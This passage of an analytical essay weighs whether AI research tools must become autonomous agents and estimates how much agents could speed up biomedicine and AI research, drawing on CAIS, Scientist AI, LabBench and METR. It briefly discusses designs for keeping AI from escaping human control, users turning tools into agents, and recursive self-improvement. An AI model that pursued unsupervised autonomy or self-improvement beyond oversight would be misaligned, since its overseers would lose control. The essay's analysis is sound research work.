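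Drexler also suggests how such a system could find the right service for a task. A neural network would turn descriptions of tasks and services into lists of numbers, giving similar tasks similar numbers. The system would then send each task to the service with the closest numbers, or to a service that builds new services if none was close. Online shops already use this kind of matching to search through billions of products. However, finding a relevant service is easier than judging whether its answer is right or deciding what to do next.

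In biomedical research, AI services would model biological systems, plan experiments, and manage projects and budgets, while people would still choose the overall strategy. Drexler argues that little would be lost by leaving strategy to people, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategic choices rarely have to be made in seconds. The law also requires human oversight of clinical work, which services could make easier by describing how each research proposal is likely to affect people.

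Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this arrangement to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where no single person understood everything. Competing AI models would draw up plans, people would choose among the plans with help from AI critics, and specialised systems would carry out the work within fixed budgets. Drexler expects AI to get around many bottlenecks by replacing whole processes instead of speeding up their parts, but does not estimate how much time this would save.

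In 2019, Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for one generic system to learn. That prediction now looks doubtful because general models have since overtaken dedicated theorem provers in mathematics. Developers are therefore less likely to rely on specialised services, but the mathematics results don't show that such services couldn't do the work.

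If a collection of services could move from one research step to the next without human direction, it would be a broadly capable agent, even if none of its parts had long-term goals. CAIS is therefore an alternative to such an agent only while people make the main choices between steps, and those choices take time.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about what caused the available data, giving more weight to theories that are shorter and fit the data better. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The other part would answer questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. If two equally weighted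 theories give a compound a 90% and a 10% chance of working, the answer is 50%.

For research, the system would form competing theories from existing data and propose experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty about which is right. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

Choosing experiments this way could save a lot of work. Suppose that exactly one of 100 equally likely theories is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 50 experiments on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining theories, seven would be enough. Real experiments are noisy and rarely divide theories so neatly. The seven experiments would also have to run one after another, because the choice of each depends on the last result. A laboratory with enough equipment could instead test all 100 theories at once. Choosing experiments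 better may therefore save more money than time.

Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions and have no preferences about what happens in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act before it can escape human control, so removing any one of these would prevent most such risks. But they acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach some goal, acting on its answers and telling it what happened.

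In 2025 the full Scientist AI system was only a research plan. Researchers had tested the underlying methods only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small neural networks to generate. People would still run the experiments, so even a perfect Scientist AI could not speed up research tenfold in a field where experiments take more than a tenth of the time, unless it also made most of them unnecessary.

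### Why people may turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace tools with agents because agents perform better. The argument rests partly on Amdahl's law. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time an automated trading system takes to make a decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. Branwen also describes chess in which people and computers play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

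How well this applies to research depends on how long experiments take. If an experiment takes ten weeks and a person takes a day to choose the next one, removing the person speeds up the cycle by only 2%. If robots cut the experiment to a day, the person's decision takes up half the cycle, and removing the person doubles its speed. The better narrow tools become, the more a laboratory gains by letting AI make the decisions as well.

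Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect. A tool that predicts which molecules will make good drugs must learn from whatever trials people have already run, while an agent could seek out the results that would teach it most. An agent can also choose just to answer questions, so it should never do worse than a tool once it has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. But a system doesn't need long-term goals to choose data well. Scientist AI would use a fixed calculation to select informative experiments, which people would then run.

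Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe an experience that fits Branwen's argument. They had little success with several generations of AI research tools that they built to work under their close direction, with each result checked by them. They then gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, papers and computing tools, and told them to make progress and not stop. By their account, the agents produced more in a day than the supervised tools ever had. Within weeks, they had written research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

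Newer models did most of the work in the later runs, so this was not a controlled comparison. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review everything, and they have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has yet carried out. Removing people from the work greatly increased the number of unreviewed theoretical results, but it is too early to say how much it increased the number of reliable ones.

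Laboratories may also adopt agents gradually. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) treats AI assistants and agents as points on a continuum, since some AI research assistants already do part of their work autonomously. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) predicts that AI will move from tool towards collaborator as it learns to use researchers' tools. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, AI companies are also trying to make their systems more agentic because their users want it.

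### Joining the tools together

Combining narrow tools may require general ability. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that getting many bounded services to work well together on a new task requires a broad understanding of the world. A service in charge of the others would probably also have to carry out complex plans over long periods, which would make it much like the general agent that comprehensive AI services are meant to replace.

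Ngo expects Drexler to reply that this overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo doubts that such a system could compete with a unified one, because many tasks don't divide neatly. Writing the essay about CAIS, for example, meant keeping an overall impression of the theory in mind and revising it throughout, and it is hard to see how separate services would share that work.

In a narrow field, people can link the research steps in advance. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe Adam, a "robot scientist" from the 2000s that generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Adam could move between these steps only because people had already built its model of yeast, its tests and its range of possible hypotheses. Newer self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots run them, also need people to set the objective.

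Connecting narrow tools becomes harder when results are surprising. If a drug fails in mice, the problem may be the target, the dose or the mice themselves, and each explanation calls for a different next step. Twenty tools in a fixed sequence need only 19 connections, but they need 380 if any tool might have to pass its results to any other.

*SciToolAgent* (2025) describes a more flexible system, in which a language model chooses among hundreds of tools for biology, chemistry and materials science, while earlier systems typically handled fewer than 20. The system relies on a map of what each tool requires and which others it works with. But compatible tools must also be set up correctly. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) warns that even a small mistake in the settings of a biology program or physics simulation can make its results scientifically invalid.

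SciToolAgent's use of a general language model supports Ngo's view that combining tools takes broad ability, but it doesn't show that the system must pursue a goal for months. An AI system could recommend the next tool, explain why, and wait for a person to approve the choice.

### Which steps need which abilities

An AI system can have broad skills, act on goals over time, or model other minds without doing the other two, though debates about agents often conflate these properties. A language model that answers a question and stops may have very broad skills but no lasting goal, while a self-driving car acts on a goal for the length of a journey but can only drive. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would approve of. These models would need to represent human concerns but would not need to pursue any goal. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that Scientist AI could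 predict the behaviour of agents, even deceptive ones, without being an agent.

A broadly capable agent has both breadth and the ability to pursue goals over time. The table shows roughly which properties three of the remaining steps need.

| Step | Breadth of skill | Acting on goals over time | Modelling other minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Yes | No | Helpful |
| Designing experiments | Mostly within one field | No | Mainly when people are the subjects |
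| Coordinating people | Some | Yes | Yes |

Choosing a problem takes broad knowledge because someone has to judge whether it is solvable, whether anyone has already solved it and what an answer would be worth. An AI system could rank problems by these standards without having goals of its own if people told it what they valued. Knowing what other scientists would find useful also helps, and the researchers who make the final choice can supply that knowledge. If they take five weeks to choose, that is 5% of a 100-week project but half of a 10-week one.

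Designing an experiment mostly takes knowledge of one field, its equipment and its statistics. A long series of experiments also requires a record of earlier results, but a system with no memory could read that record each time. When the subjects are people, the designer has to anticipate that some will miss doses or drop out, and past trials provide data for predicting this.

Coordination is the only step that clearly requires a model of other people. Someone running a trial at 47 centres may have to find out why one has stopped recruiting, what an ethics committee is worried about, and whether a collaborator has promised too much. They must also pursue the same goal for years. AI tools can draft messages and predict objections while people maintain the relationships and make the decisions.

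Leaving coordination to people limits how much research can speed up. In the 2012 survey of American investigators, administration after an award, such as managing staff and buying equipment, took 13.6% of research time. If people kept doing all of it at the same speed, research could become at most 7.4 times as fast, even if everything else became instant. If everything else became 20 times as fast, a tenfold overall speedup would require people to do this administration about 2.4 times as fast.

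Narrow tools and human researchers may be able to cover the remaining steps. Some coordination, such as routine purchasing, requires little understanding of other people, so narrow tools could do it. Coordination delays a project only when other work has to wait for it. In a year-long drug trial, people can do much of the coordination while patients are taking the drug, so handing it to an AI system would save little time.

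## Whether broadly capable agents would remove the limits

If a broadly capable agent ran a whole research project, nobody would have to carry results from one tool to the next. But mice would still take months to breed, and patients would still have to take a drug for a year before anyone knew whether it worked. The overall speedup depends on how much of the project's time is spent on waits like these and how well agents do everything else.

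### Estimates for nine research tasks

The most detailed estimates for biomedicine come from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divide a project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethical approval and permits, carrying out the experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the paper and getting it published. They class carrying out the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

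Hebenstreit and colleagues then collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or much higher, above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive ones. At the low end, a robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. At the high end, an AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Based on the lower group, they estimate that current general-purpose AI can make cognitive and physical work about twice as fast. For future systems that need almost no supervision, they assume speedups of 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for physical work.

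If a project divides its time equally between cognitive and physical work, these future rates reduce the cognitive work to 0.5% of the project's original time and the physical work to 2%, for an overall speedup of 40. But if 10% of the time can't be shortened at all, and the rest is split equally, the project takes about 12% of its original time and the speedup falls to about 8. Even infinitely fast agents would raise it only to 10.

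Hebenstreit and colleagues give the example of a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that AI can speed up, and three months of biological processes, such as cell growth, that it can't.

| Speed of cognitive work | Speed of laboratory work | Months | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | Unchanged | 12.2 | 3 |
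| 100 times | 2 times | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.6 | 10 |

An agent that did all the desk work a hundred times as fast would therefore make this project only three times as fast. A tenfold speedup would also require very fast laboratory robots, and the three months of biology would then take up 83% of the project's time. If the biology took six months instead of three, the speedup could not exceed sixfold.

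The highest rates in the literature may not apply to whole projects. They often come from single tasks under ideal conditions, and some measure throughput. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person who needs half a day for each. This was partly because it handled 16 samples at once. A project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last would gain much less.

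### The doubts of senior researchers

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the future rates to projects they had led. These projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a hundredfold speedup was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about forming hypotheses, and seven thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for carrying out experiments. They were less sceptical about paperwork. Four of seven found the rate for ethical approval plausible, and four of eight found the rate for writing papers plausible.

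Eight people are a very small sample, and they were judging technology that did not exist yet. But they knew what had taken time in their own projects. One had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to wait three months after a treatment to measure its effect.

Their doubts matter a lot for the overall speedup. Suppose that six of the 24 cognitive months in the example go to hypotheses and experiment design, and that agents only double the speed of these tasks and the laboratory work. The project then takes 10.7 months, a speedup of 3.4, even though the other cognitive work is a hundred times as fast.

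The rates for approvals and publication depend more on institutions than on AI. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which ethical approval took 50 to 138 days on average and papers took an average of 199 days to go from preprint to publication. In another study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. An agent could write a review in minutes, but this would help only if journals accepted it. If going from preprint to publication still took 199 days, the 36-month project would take about 10 months at the highest rates, a speedup of 3.6. The delay matters less in fields where scientists build on preprints.

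All eight researchers thought the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools would limit the speedup at least moderately, and six called this limit major or crucial. Most considered the need for people to set strategic direction a minor or insignificant limit. They apparently expected more delay from scientists adapting to AI than from scientists deciding what it should work on.

### A century of biology in ten years

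Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more optimistic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy can work alone for weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct people or control laboratory equipment. With such systems, Amodei expects the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to take 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speedup.

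The forecast relies on a small number of major discoveries, roughly one a year, many of them new ways to measure or alter living things. Amodei thinks they account for more than half of all progress in biology and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. Three observations support this view. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries came from projects with little money. And some could have come years earlier: CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, was known for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool.

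Other explanations are possible. Scientists who succeed once attract better students and more equipment, which makes a second success more likely. Lab work also accounted for some of the CRISPR delay. Researchers described the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment confirmed their role in immunity until 2007. An agent might have thought of that experiment much sooner, but someone would still have had to grow the bacteria and expose them to viruses.

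Amodei doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in a year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Suppose five discoveries must be made in order, and each takes three four-month rounds of experiments. The fifth would take at least five years to reach, however many agents worked on it. But a hundred such discoveries that didn't depend on each other could all be made within a year if there were enough laboratories. Amodei believes that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries are independent, so the forecast depends more on running more projects at once than on shortening each one.

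Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* responds to the forecast by arguing that biologists would have to get much better at running experiments quickly and collecting good data. Amodei's agents would not be confined to a computer, so Jones's limit on AI that can do only digital tasks applies to them less strictly. But a robot or a person still has to carry out each experiment they direct, so more throughput requires more laboratory work.

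Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, since a small benefit is hard to tell from chance without a huge trial. The mRNA COVID vaccines worked very well and received approval in nine months. He thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

A trial of a treatment with a large effect needs fewer patients, but it doesn't always take less time. A vaccine trial can finish once enough people have caught the virus, which happens quickly in a pandemic, but a trial for a slow disease has to wait until untreated patients get measurably worse. Drugs against ageing would take longest to test, and Amodei is especially hopeful that animal, cell or computer models that predict human results more accurately will help with those.

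### How much of research is new

*The Novelty Bottleneck* reaches a similar speedup from a different starting point. If agents instantly do the 90% of research that is routine, the novel 10% of a century's progress still takes ten years. Finishing in five years would require the novel part to be no more than 5%. According to the paper, Amodei's forecast is consistent with this model, and the work would take years rather than months because each insight depends on earlier ones, which extra agents can't change.

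This agreement doesn't make the forecast much more credible, because the 90/10 split is an assumption. The simple calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting agents' work. In one of the paper's simulations, a tenth of decisions are new, and the agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of new ones right. Instructing the agent on a new decision takes one unit of human effort, and total human effort comes to 0.377 units per decision. If people working without AI would spend one unit on every decision, the speedup is about 2.7 rather than 10.

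Better agents would help. The paper's most capable agent gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of new ones right, catches 80% of its own mistakes and needs less checking. When a tenth of the decisions are new, the same formula gives a speedup of 7.4.

The model is less convincing about the frontier of knowledge. It assumes that people must specify every decision the agent can't predict, and the paper concluded in March 2026 that agents speed up the use of existing knowledge but not exploration. General models have since settled a series of longstanding open problems in mathematics, including Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, so the share of research that only people can do is evidently not fixed.

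Mathematics may be a special case, since software can check its proofs. The paper accepts that automatic checking reduces the human effort spent on new problems. It also says that if its main conclusion turns out to be wrong, the most likely reason is an agent that can learn during a task. In biology, finding out whether an idea is right can take months of laboratory work, so agents get far less feedback than in mathematics.

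### Choosing the next experiment

In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) considers a future in which AI stops gaining new kinds of ability, because of regulation or because progress stalls. Such AI could still become faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable, and developers could train it on ordinary new material such as robotics simulations. TsviBT asks which tasks in biology would then become 10 or 100 times as fast, and suggests that some, such as designing novel experiments and understanding concepts, would speed up only a little, much as the senior researchers expected.

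*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026), a test of AI agents, supports this view. Its 20 tasks are built from the private records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, the agent receives the evidence that a laboratory had when it faced a decision, and has to say what to do next. Its answer is then compared with what the laboratory concluded and did, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

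The best two of five agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing to or ranking an option. No agent met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first.

The agents often had the knowledge they needed. In one task, a compound strongly activated a signalling pathway in dying cells, but nobody had tested whether the pathway was killing them. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the researchers added the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Similar hints reversed four other decisions that every agent had got wrong.

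Better training might therefore close much of the gap. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answer, which nobody does at the start of a real project. The scores also measure agreement with the laboratory's choice, which may not have been the best one. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, offers to produce more such tasks for AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that the tasks are needed.

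A bad choice wastes little time when an agent can try again in seconds, but it wastes a lot when each attempt takes weeks. Suppose each experiment takes five weeks. A scientist who spends a week choosing each experiment and needs four to settle the question finishes in 24 weeks, while an agent that chooses instantly but needs five experiments finishes in 25.

People can also help agents choose more valuable questions. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes looking for problems that suit the abilities of Anthropic's Claude. The result was BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations. Claude found uses for these calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered to them. An agent with broad knowledge can thus find links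 that few people would notice, but still need a specialist to judge which are worth pursuing.

### Agents and laboratory results

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that its agents had made mostly on their own. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a massive DNA database, and the agents found a system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR. This is close to the kind of discovery that Amodei's forecast depends on. But the company's experts don't know what the system does, so they can't yet say whether it will be useful. The agents greatly shortened the search, but finding out what enzymes do in a living cell takes experiments.

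Other research agents also depend on people for the physical work. Co-Scientist and Robin, the two systems that prompted Blekhman's essay, propose experiments for scientists to carry out. Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* describes a similar assistant, Biomni, from Stanford University. When systems like these find a promising treatment, part of the credit belongs to the people who ran the tests. Comparing the AI's working time with a scientist's leaves out those tests, which are the slowest part of the research.

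Connecting AI directly to automated equipment shortens that part less than one might expect. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that did this and took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by other methods. The project's developers thought better planning could reduce the time to two months, and running continuously could reduce it to one or two weeks. If they are right, most of the six months had nothing to do with the AI's ability or the biology, and a laboratory could remove much of the delay by organising the work differently.

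### Research on AI itself

AI research experiments run on computers, with no animals to breed or patients to recruit. If slow physical steps are what hold agents back, agents should speed up this field more than most. The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

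Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

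METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7.

This is direct evidence that capable agents can speed up a whole field of research, not just single tasks. But it comes from one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. And a model's higher benchmark scores may come from a few good ideas, so the index doesn't measure how many research projects the company now finishes.

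A twofold speedup is far below the tenfold threshold, but it may soon increase. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of better AI systems, less than a year away. Amdahl's law is a reason for caution about such extrapolations, because as agents do the coding and analysis faster, waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

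A second study, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), with Benjamin Jones as one of its lead authors, combines usage data, a survey of researchers and an economic model to estimate how far AI could speed up research. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every non-physical step, output in these fields could rise by as much as 15 or 16 times.

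That would be a transformative speedup, but only in fields that need little physical work. The figures are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts, and they come from a company that sells AI to researchers. The study also found that researchers used Claude mainly for analysing data and writing, although the 528 people surveyed rated generating ideas and collecting data as the most important tasks. Tasks that depend on physical work hardly appeared in the 207,049 sessions that Anthropic examined.

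### What agents add to narrow tools

Removing handoffs, an agent's main advantage over a set of narrow tools, matters more as the tools improve. In the 36-month project, suppose narrow tools do all nine tasks as fast as an agent would, but people take a week at each of the eight handoffs between tasks. At today's estimated rates, the handoffs lengthen the project from 19.5 months to 21.3, so an agent that removed them would make it only 9% faster. At the highest rates, they lengthen it from 3.6 months to 5.4, so the agent would raise the overall speedup from 6.6 to 10.

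Agents could also make up for a shortage of researchers. Each additional project that relies on narrow tools needs trained people to plan it and connect its steps. A company with enough chips can add agents by running more copies. This could increase the number of projects completed each year, even in fields where no project gets any shorter.

Extra drug trials would still compete for patients, doctors and equipment. Ten trials the size of rentosertib's phase III would need 3,200 people with IPF who were eligible and willing to take part. Laboratories could buy more robots and microscopes, but neither money nor intelligence would increase the number of patients with a rare disease.

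Some waits might disappear if agents found a faster way to learn the same thing. For example, an agent might discover a change in the blood after four weeks of treatment that predicts how well a patient's lungs will work after a year. A narrow tool could find it too, if someone thought to look. Either way, researchers would have to follow patients for the full year, probably in several trials of different drugs, before they could trust the early sign. Trials of later drugs for the disease could then be much shorter.
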